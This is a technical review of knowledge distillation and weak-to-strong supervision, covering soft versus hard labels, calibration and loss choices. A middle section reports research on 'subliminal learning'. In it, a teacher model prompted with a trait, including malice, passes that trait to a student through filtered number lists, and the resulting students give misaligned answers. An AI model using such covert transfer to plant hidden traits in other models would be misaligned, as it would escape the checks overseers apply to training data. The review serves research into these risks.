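Nagarajan and colleagues explain this through the speed at which gradient descent learns different patterns. In linear regression, the inputs vary a lot in some directions and little in others. Write λ for the amount of variation in one direction. After training for a time T, a teacher that starts from zero has learned the share 1 − exp(−λT) of the correct weight in that direction, so it learns strong directions first. The student fits the teacher's outputs instead of the correct ones, so after a time t it has learned only

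(1 − exp(−λt)) × (1 − exp(−λT))

If each model trains for 3 units of time, the teacher learns 95% of the correct weight in a strong direction (λ = 1) and 26% in a weak one (λ = 0.1). The student learns 90% and 7%, so it loses little of what the teacher learned in the strong direction but most of what it learned in the weak one. This filtering depends on stopping early, because a student that trained forever would match the teacher in both directions.

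Distillation can remove some of a teacher's errors. When researchers gave part of CIFAR-100 wrong labels, the teacher had low confidence on the mislabelled images, and its student fitted them even less well. The student also beat its teacher by 3%. In the linear theory, however, an error passes to the student almost intact if it lies along a direction in which the data vary a lot. A student would therefore copy less of a supervisor's scattered mistakes than of a consistent preference for long answers, for example, if answer length varies a lot in the data.

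The filtering can also remove correct patterns that the teacher has only partly learned. To test this, Nagarajan and colleagues trained one ResNet-56 teacher until it fitted all of the CIFAR-100 training labels, and another that fitted only half of them. Distillation from the fully fitted teacher gave a better student than ordinary training with correct labels, while distillation from the half-fitted teacher gave a worse one. Switching to the correct labels partway through training helped the half-fitted teacher's student but harmed the fully fitted teacher's student. A weak supervisor is more like the half-fitted teacher, because it is wrong about many of the inputs it labels. However, weak-to-strong training has no correct labels to switch to.

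### Classes on which students get worse

A student can improve on average and still do worse on particular classes. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared distilled students with networks of the same design trained only on the correct labels. The table shows how self-distillation changed accuracy, in percentage points, on all classes together and on the classes with the lowest accuracy. The "long-tailed" datasets have 100 times as many images of the most common class as of the rarest.

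| Dataset and network | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 (worst 10) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | −0.13 | −3.80 (worst 10) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | +1.93 | +3.33 (worst 1) |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | +2.17 | −1.46 (worst 1) |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | +1.92 | +4.40 (worst 1) |

The worst class improved on long-tailed CIFAR-10, so the harm is not universal and rare classes alone do not cause it. To find the cause, Lukasik and colleagues sorted the classes of long-tailed CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. For each test image they computed the margin, the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. A teacher that gives the correct class 0.2 and a wrong class 0.7 has a margin of −0.5.

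In five of the ten groups, the teacher's average margin was negative, so it was often confidently wrong. In those groups the student was generally even less accurate, having copied much of the teacher's misplaced confidence and added errors of its own. This would fit Nagarajan and colleagues' account if the few images of a rare class form a weak pattern that the teacher learned badly and the student learned worse.

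Distillation can also lower accuracy for some groups of people while raising the average. On the Adult dataset of census records, distillation between random forests (models made of many decision trees) raised average accuracy by 3.10 points but lowered it by 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 points for Black women. All of these comparisons are with students trained on correct labels, so they do not show whether thresholded labels from the same teachers would have done less damage.

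As a remedy, Lukasik and colleagues reduce the teacher's influence on the classes where it is unreliable and rely more on the correct labels there, which again assumes that correct labels exist. More recently, *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) questions adjusting the teacher's labels. Common fixes such as raising the temperature, dropping labels with low confidence or adding noise are meant to soften the effect of the teacher's biases, it argues, but the student is still trained to imitate the teacher. Thresholding the labels doesn't change that objective either.

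### Random labels that pass to the student

In the experiments so far, a student might agree with its teacher because both had learned the same real pattern. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, ruled this out by giving the teacher random labels. They scattered points on a plane, assigned each to one of three classes at random, and trained a small network until it had memorised every label. They then trained a student of the same size on 60% of the points and tested it on the other 40%.

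The 60% of points the student trained on could reveal the labels of the rest only through the teacher. A student trained on class labels got about 30% of the held-out points right, close to the one in three expected from guessing, while a student trained on the teacher's soft labels got about 50% right. Because the teacher classified all of its points correctly, the class labels were identical to its thresholded labels. Thresholding therefore removed everything the student could have learned about the held-out labels.

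This makes it the cleanest test of whether soft labels can carry something like an error. A random label is like an arbitrary mistake by a supervisor, because no real pattern would lead the student to it. The student probably picks it up from the shape of the teacher's function. To memorise a point, the teacher has to bend its decision boundaries around it, which also changes its probabilities at neighbouring points.

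Behrens and Zdeborová ran a second experiment on a task with a real rule, adding two whole numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. Each teacher, a one-layer transformer, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. A network on this task first memorises its training pairs and only much later learns the rule. The researchers stopped two teachers while they were still mostly memorising and let another continue until it had learned the rule. Each student then trained on part of its teacher's training pairs.

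At a temperature of 10, students of the memorising teachers correctly predicted every held-out pair that their teacher had memorised, once they had trained on enough of the other memorised pairs. On pairs outside the teacher's training data, they did as poorly as the teacher even after training five times as long, because the soft labels had tied them to a function that was wrong on most of the task.

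At a temperature of 0.1, where soft labels are nearly the same as thresholded ones, the choice of teacher no longer mattered. Given enough pairs, a student learned the rule by itself and outperformed a teacher that had only memorised. This setup favours hard labels because all of them were correct. The teacher made errors only on pairs it did not label for the student, so those errors could reach the student only through the teacher's probabilities. A weak supervisor also makes mistakes on the inputs it labels, and thresholding keeps those mistakes.

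The effect also appears with only two classes. In a binary task with random labels and linear models, Behrens and Zdeborová found that a student's accuracy on held-out points ranged from near chance to perfect, depending on how many labels it had relative to the number of input dimensions. For networks with one hidden layer, accuracy jumped once there were enough soft labels to determine the teacher's function. With fewer labels, a student could fit all of them and still differ from the teacher elsewhere.

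These students copied their teachers much more completely than the ResNets of Stanton and colleagues did, probably because small networks on simple tasks are easier to fit. In the closest case to a large pretrained student, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on token sequences with random classes. A student trained on its soft labels also did better than guessing on held-out sequences. But when the classes are random, pretraining can't help a student recognise a wrong label, whereas a strong student may already favour the right answer when its supervisor gives the wrong one.

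## Token probabilities versus sampled text in language-model distillation

A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary, and for any piece of text it computes the probability that each token comes next. To write, it picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. A student can therefore learn from another language model either by matching the teacher's full distribution over the next token, which amounts to a soft label at every position, or by training on text that the teacher wrote.

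Text generated by the teacher contains sampled labels if the teacher draws each token at random, and thresholded labels if it always takes the most likely one. Burns and colleagues used the second method, called greedy decoding, for their chess labels.

### Words and whole sentences as labels

The distinction goes back to Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, who wanted to shrink translation models. Their word-level method applies the usual soft-label loss at each position of a human translation:

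L = −Σⱼ Σₖ q(tⱼ = k | s, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁) log p(tⱼ = k | s, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

Here s is the source sentence, tⱼ is the j-th word of the translation, k ranges over the words in the vocabulary, q is the teacher's probability, and p is the student's.

The sequence-level method treats a whole translation as a single class. An exact soft label would need the teacher's probability for every possible translation, and the number of possible translations grows exponentially with length. Kim and Rush therefore train the student only on the teacher's most probable translation. They approximate this translation with beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step.

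Keeping only the teacher's most likely sentence can give a different result from keeping only its most likely word at each step (greedy decoding). Suppose a teacher gives the first word "the" a probability of 0.6 and "a" 0.4. After "the", two continuations have a probability of 0.5 each, and after "a", one continuation has 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "the" and produces a sentence with a probability of 0.30, but the most likely sentence starts with "a" and has a probability of 0.36.

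Kim and Rush used a vocabulary of 50,000 words for English-to-German translation. A full distribution over it contains 49,999 independent numbers, since the probabilities must sum to 1. A word in the teacher's written output gives only its position in the vocabulary, which takes at most 15.6 bits. For a 25-word sentence, the student receives about 1.25 million numbers from the full distributions, compared with 25 from the text.

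These counts exaggerate the practical difference, because most of the 50,000 probabilities are close to zero and hardly affect training at a temperature of 1. A written word also usually gives less than 15.6 bits, since the preceding text makes it largely predictable. The English-German teacher had a perplexity of 6.7 on the test translations, so its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 6.7 equally likely words, or about 2.7 bits per word.

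*KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, calls the word-level method "soft distillation" and the sequence-level method "hard distillation". The second term covers both sampled and thresholded text, although only sampled text preserves the teacher's probabilities on average. Sampled text preserves them less directly than sampled labels do in a small classification task, because long passages almost never repeat word for word. The student usually gets one draw in each context and has to generalise from similar contexts to learn the rest of the distribution.

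### Better translations, worse probabilities

Kim and Rush compared both methods using a student with 84 million parameters and a teacher with 221 million. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the average probability that each model assigned to its own greedy translation.

| English to German | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity | Probability of own translation |
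|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
| Student without a teacher | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
| Student, word-level | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Student, sequence-level | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 16.9% |

The student trained only on the teacher's text translated much better than the one trained on its probabilities (word-level distillation), and with greedy decoding it also beat the teacher. The word-level student also trained on the human translations, with equal weight on both losses. On a smaller Thai-English dataset, the two methods were closer, and word-level distillation was slightly ahead with beam search, at 13.6 against 13.4.

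However, the sequence-level student did not reproduce the teacher's probabilities well. It gave its own greedy translation 13 times the probability that the teacher gave to the teacher's greedy translation, and its high perplexity means that it gave human translations very low probabilities. Kim and Rush suggest that it translated well because it no longer had to use its limited capacity to model every possible translation. A strong student has spare capacity, so training on the teacher's text may not have this advantage in weak supervision.

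### Agreement and accuracy in language models

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen and Llama models into smaller ones of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. One of their three methods trained the student on the teacher's text alone, while the other two used the teacher's token probabilities. On mathematics and commonsense questions, the three methods' average results did not differ significantly. On instruction following, both methods that used probabilities improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but training on text alone did not.

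They then ranked students by performance and by how often their final answers matched their teacher's. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the correlation was between −0.09 and −0.63, and it was statistically significant only for MultiArith (−0.63) and SVAMP (−0.37). None of the correlations on the commonsense tasks were significant. The researchers also measured how closely the students' written reasoning matched the teachers', and found no significant correlation with performance.

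So a student in these experiments could perform well without closely copying its teacher. The correlations don't show that copying less would improve a given student, because they pool students of different sizes with different teachers. The paper also uses "performance" both for a student's accuracy and for its gain from distillation, which makes the negative values harder to interpret.

In another test, Ramesh and colleagues added random noise to the teacher's logits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 typically changes a token's odds by a factor of 2.7, yet a 1.5-billion-parameter student of a 3-billion-parameter teacher lost only 3.6% on mathematics. With a standard deviation of 5, the factor is about 148, and the accuracy of a smaller student of the same teacher fell from 55.9% to 5.9%. A student can average out moderate random noise, but not the patterned errors that a weak supervisor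 is more likely to make. A teacher with no fine-tuning on the task is closer to that case, and students of such a teacher saw their performance fall by as much as 40%.

Softening the labels also helped only within a narrow range of temperatures. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 improved the 1.5-billion-parameter student from 65.1% to 66.9% on mathematics, but at 5 the smallest student scored 8.3%. In the image experiments of Kim and colleagues, however, a temperature of 20 worked well with a good teacher. One likely reason is that a language model has tens of thousands of wrong tokens to choose from at each position, and a high temperature moves much of the probability to them.

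### One answer from a teacher with many

A teacher that writes one answer per question leaves out the other answers it might have given. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, examined what happens to this uncertainty. In linear regression, the teacher's answers consist of a prediction plus random noise with variance σ². If the test inputs resemble the training inputs, their result for the student's expected squared error is roughly

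B + σ²d / (nk)

where B is the teacher's own systematic error, d the number of features, n the number of inputs and k the number of answers the teacher gives for each. (There is also a constant term for noise in the correct answers.) More data or more answers per input shrink the second term and leave B as it was.

Cui and Pei also fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, on answers that GPT-2 wrote to biomedical questions. With one sampled answer per question, the students' answers varied less than the teacher's. They explain that a student trained on a single draw learns only one of the teacher's possible answers. This should happen when a student memorises each answer, but a student that generalises across questions from sampled labels has no such reason to vary less. In their second experiment, with 20 students trained on identical answers, the students' answers varied very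 slightly more than the teacher's.

Students copied the teacher more closely when they were trained on several of its answers per question. The share of variation in the students' noise that matched the teacher's rose from 0.071 with one answer to 0.138 with five, and the similarity of the students' answers to the correct ones rose from 0.319 to 0.353. With a weak supervisor, repeated sampling would also show the student how often the supervisor's answers to the same question differ.

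Cui and Pei found that student classifiers trained on thresholded labels ended up about as uncertain as their teachers, although thresholding removes all information about confidence. The teachers had learned from correct hard labels, and an accurate teacher's thresholded labels are almost the same as those. The student can therefore reach a similar level of confidence by repeating the teacher's training.

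The language-model students were also sensitive to their initial weights. Small random changes to DistilGPT2 before fine-tuning made the students' answers less similar to the teacher's and to one another's.

### Traits in unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from unrelated text, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt, the standing instruction a language model receives before a conversation, tells the teacher to love cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. After fine-tuning on the remaining answers, a student that never saw the prompt may name the cat as its favourite animal.

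Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. The share of answers naming the target animal rose from 1.1% to 30.7% for owls, from 1.7% to 6.5% for cats and from 0.6% to 48.1% for whales. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 30 points for whales. When the prompt made the teacher malicious, 29.5% of the student's valid answers were misaligned after training on number lists, compared with none before.

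The trait does not correspond to any wrong number in the lists, so its transfer differs from a student repeating a supervisor's wrong answers. Checking each label for correctness would not prevent the trait from passing to the student.

### One gradient step from the same weights

Cloud and colleagues support their finding with a theorem about a single gradient step. A simplified version shows why shared starting weights matter. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let training change the teacher's weights by a small vector Δ. On any chosen inputs, the teacher's logits then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. If the student matches these logits with a squared-error loss, its first step is

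step = η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is a small positive number that sets the step size. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

step · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whether it trains on number lists or questions about animals. If Δ came from a small gradient step that made the teacher prefer owls, the student's loss on that preference also falls or stays the same, as long as both steps are small enough.

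The same argument works for the cross-entropy. It also holds on average for sampled text, because sampled labels have the same average gradient as soft ones. It guarantees only the direction in which the student moves, and the movement can be tiny. It also doesn't establish where long training ends. Stanton and colleagues found that starting students from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to their final agreement with the teacher.

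The guarantee does not hold if the student and teacher start from different weights. The gap between their logits then also includes their initial disagreements. Their derivatives also differ, so a step that brings the student's number lists closer to the teacher's can move its animal preferences toward or away from the teacher's.

### What remains of a trait in written tokens

We can expect some transfer when the student trains on full distributions, because an instruction to love owls slightly changes the teacher's probabilities at many positions, and the student trains on each of those changes. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues studied how the trait transfers when the student trains only on the sampled tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), they traced the transfer to a small set of "divergence tokens", which occur at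 the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. When they excluded these tokens from training, most of the transfer disappeared.

A trait can affect greedy text only at positions where it changes the teacher's most likely token. Suppose a teacher would normally continue a list with a 4 with probability 0.60 and a 7 with probability 0.40, and the owl prompt changes these to 0.65 and 0.35. Greedy decoding produces a 4 either way. If the prompt instead lowered the probability of a 4 from 0.52 to 0.47, greedy decoding would switch to a 7, and the change would appear in the student's training data.

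Sampled text can also reflect the smaller shift, through frequencies. Liu and colleagues measure it with a "preference gap", the log-probability of a text under the biased prompt minus its log-probability under neutral prompts. On text from the biased teacher, the average gap equals a KL divergence, so it is never negative. In the example it is

0.65 log(0.65/0.60) + 0.35 log(0.35/0.40) ≈ 0.005

This gap is negligible for one number, but over 10,000 such positions the gaps add up to about 53. A similar build-up occurred in training. Across four settings, the gap of a single example barely predicted how far one training step on it would move the student towards the trait, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When the researchers sorted the examples into groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.85.

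The kind of text that transfers a trait best seems to depend on the trait. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred most strongly through greedily decoded text, and a preference for eagles through text sampled at a higher temperature. They suspect that the difference depends on how confident the teacher is at the divergence tokens. If the teacher's probability is spread over several numbers, greedy text shows only the most likely one.

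### Replications and failures

Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1, and it depended heavily on the training method. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called rank limits how complex this addition can be. A Qwen student's preference for wolves was 8.9% before training. After training, it was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

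The system prompt mattered as much. A Qwen student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT chose wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested with Qwen's default prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. That conclusion may not hold for Cloud and colleagues' more consistent results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

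Some traits don't transfer at all. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) relates this to steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Steering could not produce preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not acquire these preferences from number lists either. Transfer can also be inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, and found that similar traits tended to rise together. Other traits often rose more than the teacher's own.

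### Supervisors and students with different starting weights

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor is smaller than the student, so the two cannot share starting weights. Liu and colleagues tested transfer between different models by having Qwen, Llama and Gemma each write 40,000 number lists under the owl prompt. From each set, each student trained on the 10,000 lists that it scored as having the highest preference gap. The table shows how often the students then chose owls.

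| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Every student picked up far more from a teacher of the same model type. Malicious behaviour in Qwen followed this pattern, at 45.2% with a Qwen teacher and below 0.5% with the other teachers. Yet the students learned the number lists, predicting at least 96% of the next tokens correctly. Steering vectors offer a possible explanation, since a vector extracted from one model was less reliable at predicting text that another model wrote under the same trait.

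*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) shows that traits can pass between models that do not share starting weights. They passed in both directions between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two sizes of the same public model family, and also between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, which have different architectures but divide text into similar tokens. In further experiments, which included Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, traits passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The one-step theorem no longer applies to such pairs, but independent training may produce similar enough links between unrelated tokens and traits for some of the signal to survive.

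A small supervisor and a large student from one family are more like the two Pythia models than like Qwen and Llama, so a difference in size alone does not rule out subliminal transfer. The form of the labels probably limits transfer more than the size difference does. In a yes-or-no task, a sampled or thresholded label gives at most one bit per example and a soft label gives one number, while a list of numbers contains many tokens that can carry information about a trait.

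Ordinary labelling errors, such as a preference for long answers, need no shared start, because a student from any family trains on them directly.

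## How the supervisor's confidence in its mistakes changes what the student learns

Hard labels give all of a supervisor's mistakes the same weight, while soft labels give a confident mistake more weight than a hesitant one. Whether this helps the student depends on whether the supervisor is more confident in its mistakes or in its correct answers.

### Ten inputs that the student treats alike

Suppose ten inputs all belong to class 1, and the student cannot tell them apart, so it gives each the same probability p of being class 1. The supervisor labels six correctly and four incorrectly. Training with cross-entropy loss brings p to the average label. With hard labels, that average is 0.60 regardless of the supervisor's confidence, so the student chooses class 1 for all ten inputs and repeats none of the four mistakes.

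With soft labels, what the student learns depends on the supervisor's confidence. If the supervisor is 0.9 sure when it is right and 0.6 sure when it is wrong, class 1 gets a probability of 0.9 on six inputs and 0.4 on four, which averages 0.70. If it is 0.6 sure when it is right and 0.9 sure when it is wrong, class 1 gets 0.6 on six inputs and 0.1 on four, which averages 0.40. The student then gets all ten wrong, including the six that the supervisor labelled correctly.

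In general, the average soft label for the true class is

m = a · c_right + (1 − a)(1 − c_wrong)

where a is the supervisor's accuracy on the group, c_right its average confidence when it is right, and c_wrong its average confidence when it is wrong. Subtracting one half gives

m − ½ = a(c_right − ½) − (1 − a)(c_wrong − ½)

so each label counts in proportion to how far its confidence lies above one half. If the two confidences are equal, soft and hard labels lead to the same decision. Soft labels can also rescue a student when most of the labels are wrong. A supervisor that is right on only four of the ten inputs, but 0.9 sure of those and 0.6 sure of the rest, gives an average of 0.60, compared with 0.40 for hard labels.

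The formula assumes two classes. With more, a wrong label divides 1 − c_wrong among several classes, and the true class may get only a small part. The formula also assumes that the inputs share a true class and that the student cannot tell them apart. A student that could recognise the four confident mistakes would fit them separately, repeating those four and getting the other six right.

The formula describes the end of training and doesn't account for what the student knew before. Suppose each step again changes the logit by a tenth of the gap. If the average label is 0.40, a student that starts at 0.80 for the right answer needs about 60 steps to switch to the wrong one, so early stopping could prevent the switch.

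### What calibration does and does not guarantee

A supervisor that is calibrated over the whole dataset can still mislead the student on these ten inputs. Suppose it labels 40 inputs at a confidence of 0.9 and 15 at 0.6. It is right on 36 of the 40 and 9 of the 15, so it is perfectly calibrated. But the ten inputs that the student treats alike could include all four of its mistakes at 0.9, along with six of its correct answers at 0.6.

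Calibration within each such group would. Among labels with confidence c, a share c would then be right and give the true class a probability of c, while the rest would give it 1 − c. The average label for the true class would be

c² + (1 − c)² = ½ + 2(c − ½)²

which is never below one half. Hard labels also favour the true class in this case, since a share c of them is right, so with enough inputs both kinds of label lead to the correct decision.

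The student then needs fewer inputs with soft labels. Take the earlier supervisor with half its labels at 0.55 and half at 0.95, and suppose all its inputs share a true class and its mistakes are independent. The average label for the true class is 0.705 with soft labels and 0.75 with hard ones, but soft labels vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.25 compared with 0.43. A student would need about twice as many hard labels as soft ones to be equally likely to settle on the true class.

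### Labels as votes

Labels on inputs that the student treats alike act like votes, and an old result in decision theory gives the best way to weight them. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit it to Nitzan and Paroush. Several experts vote on a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. Each expert i is right with a known probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The rule with the fewest errors weights each vote by its log-odds,

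wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

and chooses the answer with the larger total.

The reason is that independent probabilities multiply. An expert who is right 90% of the time votes yes nine times as often when the answer is yes as when it is no, so a yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by 9. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into sums, in which each vote's weight is the logarithm of its multiplier, and the answer with the larger sum is more probable. If the experts are equally accurate, their votes have equal weight and a simple majority vote is optimal, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows for combining the answers of language models.

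Neither kind of label uses these weights in ordinary training. Hard labels count every vote equally, and soft labels weight each vote by how far its confidence is from one half. Berend and Kontorovich point out that this distance approximates the log-odds when the confidence is close to one half. The table multiplies the hard-label and soft-label weights by 4 to put them on the same scale as the log-odds.

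| Supervisor's confidence | Hard label | Soft label | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 4.60 |

Soft labels give very confident labels too little weight if the confidence is justified. For example, if one label at 0.99 conflicts with three at 0.70, averaging the soft labels favours the three. But if the labels are independent and calibrated, the single label has an 89% chance of being right.

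If the supervisor's confidence is not justified, log-odds weights do more damage than soft labels. An expert whose estimated accuracy is 100% gets an infinite weight, and an estimate based on only a few past votes can easily be that high. For experts with so short a record, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a rule that weights each vote by how far the expert's estimated accuracy is from one half. Ordinary training on soft labels is therefore a cautious choice when nobody has checked the supervisor's calibration.

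### Reversing the loss

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, proposed a different loss for weak supervision. Up to a constant, the cross-entropy on soft labels is the KL divergence from the supervisor's probabilities to the student's, called the forward KL. They swap the two models to get the reverse KL, which for two classes is

p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

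where p is again the student's probability and q the supervisor's. The forward KL penalises a student heavily for giving a low probability to any class that the supervisor considers possible. The reverse KL lets the student ignore some of those classes and concentrate on the supervisor's preferred ones. Yao and colleagues argue that this is safer with a weak supervisor, whose probabilities for the less likely classes may be mostly noise.

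In a binary task, there are no further classes to ignore, and on a single input both losses are lowest at p = q. The losses differ when several inputs share an output. The average reverse KL is lowest when the student's logit equals the average of the supervisor's logits. Since a logit is a log-odds, the student makes the same decision as a log-odds vote. Reverse cross-entropy, which Yao and colleagues also tested, gives the same decision but pushes the student's probability all the way to 0 or 1. The table shows the probability that the student gives to the true class in the ten-input example.

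| Training | Supervisor surer when right | Supervisor surer when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, cross-entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Soft labels, cross-entropy | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Soft labels, reverse KL | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Soft labels, reverse cross-entropy | 1 | 0 |

Reversing the loss strengthens the effect of the supervisor's confidence in both directions. It also requires soft labels, because a hard label gives one class zero probability, which makes the loss infinite.

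Yao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a student trained with the reverse KL improves on its supervisor by at least its misfit, the distance between its outputs and the weak labels:

KL(truth, student) ≤ KL(truth, supervisor) − KL(student, supervisor)

One condition is that the set of possible students includes the correct function. Another is that the set is convex, meaning that averaging the outputs of two possible students gives another possible student. Convexity has been related to fine-tuning only the last layer of a pretrained model, but such models satisfy it only approximately, because the average of two sigmoid functions is generally not a sigmoid.

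The guarantee concerns divergence from the truth, which can improve while accuracy falls. The ten-input example meets both conditions. When the supervisor is more confident in its mistakes, its average divergence from the truth is 1.23 and the student's is 1.06. The difference exactly equals the misfit of 0.17, but the supervisor gets six inputs right and the student gets none. Training the student with ordinary cross-entropy instead lowers its divergence to 0.92, but it still gets all ten inputs wrong.

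Yao and colleagues tested the reversed losses by training GPT-2 models of four sizes to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They used one dataset about harmlessness and another about helpfulness, with 4,000 weak labels per dataset and a single epoch of training. Students trained with the reverse KL were more accurate than those trained with the forward KL in all 12 combinations of models and dataset, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. Yao and colleagues report similar trends for small Pythia models.

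The supervisors in these tests may have been more confident when they were right, as in the favourable column of the table. Another possible reason is that the two losses affect an already confident student differently. The gradient of the reverse KL on the student's logit is p(1 − p)(z − v), where p is the student's probability, z is its logit and v is the supervisor's logit. The factor p(1 − p) is small when p is close to 0 or 1. If the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.97 and the supervisor gives it 0.05, the gradient is 0.19 with the reverse KL and 0.92 with the forward KL. If the student is undecided, at 0.5, the reverse KL has the larger gradient, 0.74 compared with 0.45. The reverse KL could therefore protect pretrained knowledge, but only if the student is confident early in training.

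Yao and colleagues warn that the reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases. They also used models that are small by current standards and tested only two binary tasks.

### Why supervisors become overconfident

The weak supervisor usually learned from hard labels. Training on these keeps pushing its logits further from zero even after it classifies the training examples correctly. If it has enough parameters to fit nearly all of those examples, it may become almost certain of its answers on them and remain so on new inputs, where it is less accurate. Guo and colleagues observed that a network's calibration can get worse even while its classification error falls, and that capacity, normalisation and regularisation strongly affect calibration.

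Overfitting may not be the whole explanation. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, note that networks can overfit without becoming less accurate on new data. Theoretical results for logistic regression show that adding parameters can improve or worsen calibration. A small supervisor is not necessarily overconfident, and Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated.

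According to Mattei and Loureiro, language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) both make calibration worse. Calibration also worsens when inputs differ from the training data, although *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that it declines only slowly in some newer image models. A supervisor trained on easy examples faces this kind of shift when it labels hard ones.

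The standard remedy is to divide the supervisor's logits by a single temperature, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on a separate set of correctly labelled examples. Mattei and Loureiro prove that this is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the supervisor's predicted class. In a binary task, it also preserves the order of the supervisor's confidences, so a mistake made with 0.9 confidence remains more confident than a correct answer given with 0.6.

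Softening the labels therefore doesn't help when the supervisor is surer of its mistakes than of its correct answers. In the ten-input example, a temperature of 2 raises the average label for the true class from 0.40 to only 0.43, and higher temperatures bring it closer to 0.5 without reaching it. Making the student choose the right class would require sharpening the labels with a temperature below about 0.25, which makes them almost the same as hard labels.

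The calibration set can also give a misleading temperature. If the supervisor makes no mistakes on it, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the supervisor completely certain. A supervisor that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 examples. Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1 to avoid this. A harder problem in weak supervision is that people may have no correct labels for the tasks where they most need the student's help.

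### Limiting the confidence of preference labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic encountered both well-calibrated and overconfident labels in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a harmless chatbot without human labels for harmfulness. A language model, the feedback model, received a conversation, two possible replies and a written principle, and chose the less harmful reply. Its probabilities for the two replies became labels for a preference model, which provided the reward for training the chatbot with reinforcement learning. The feedback model was not much weaker than the student, so this was not strictly a weak-to-strong experiment.

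When the feedback model answered directly, soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the model reasoned step by step first, its reasoning usually committed it to one reply, and its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. For this version they also used a model already trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so both causes that Mattei and Loureiro name were present.

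They dealt with this by clamping the probabilities, which means replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. Limits of 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% improved them further. Without clamping, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. They give no scores for these comparisons, so the size of the effect is unclear.

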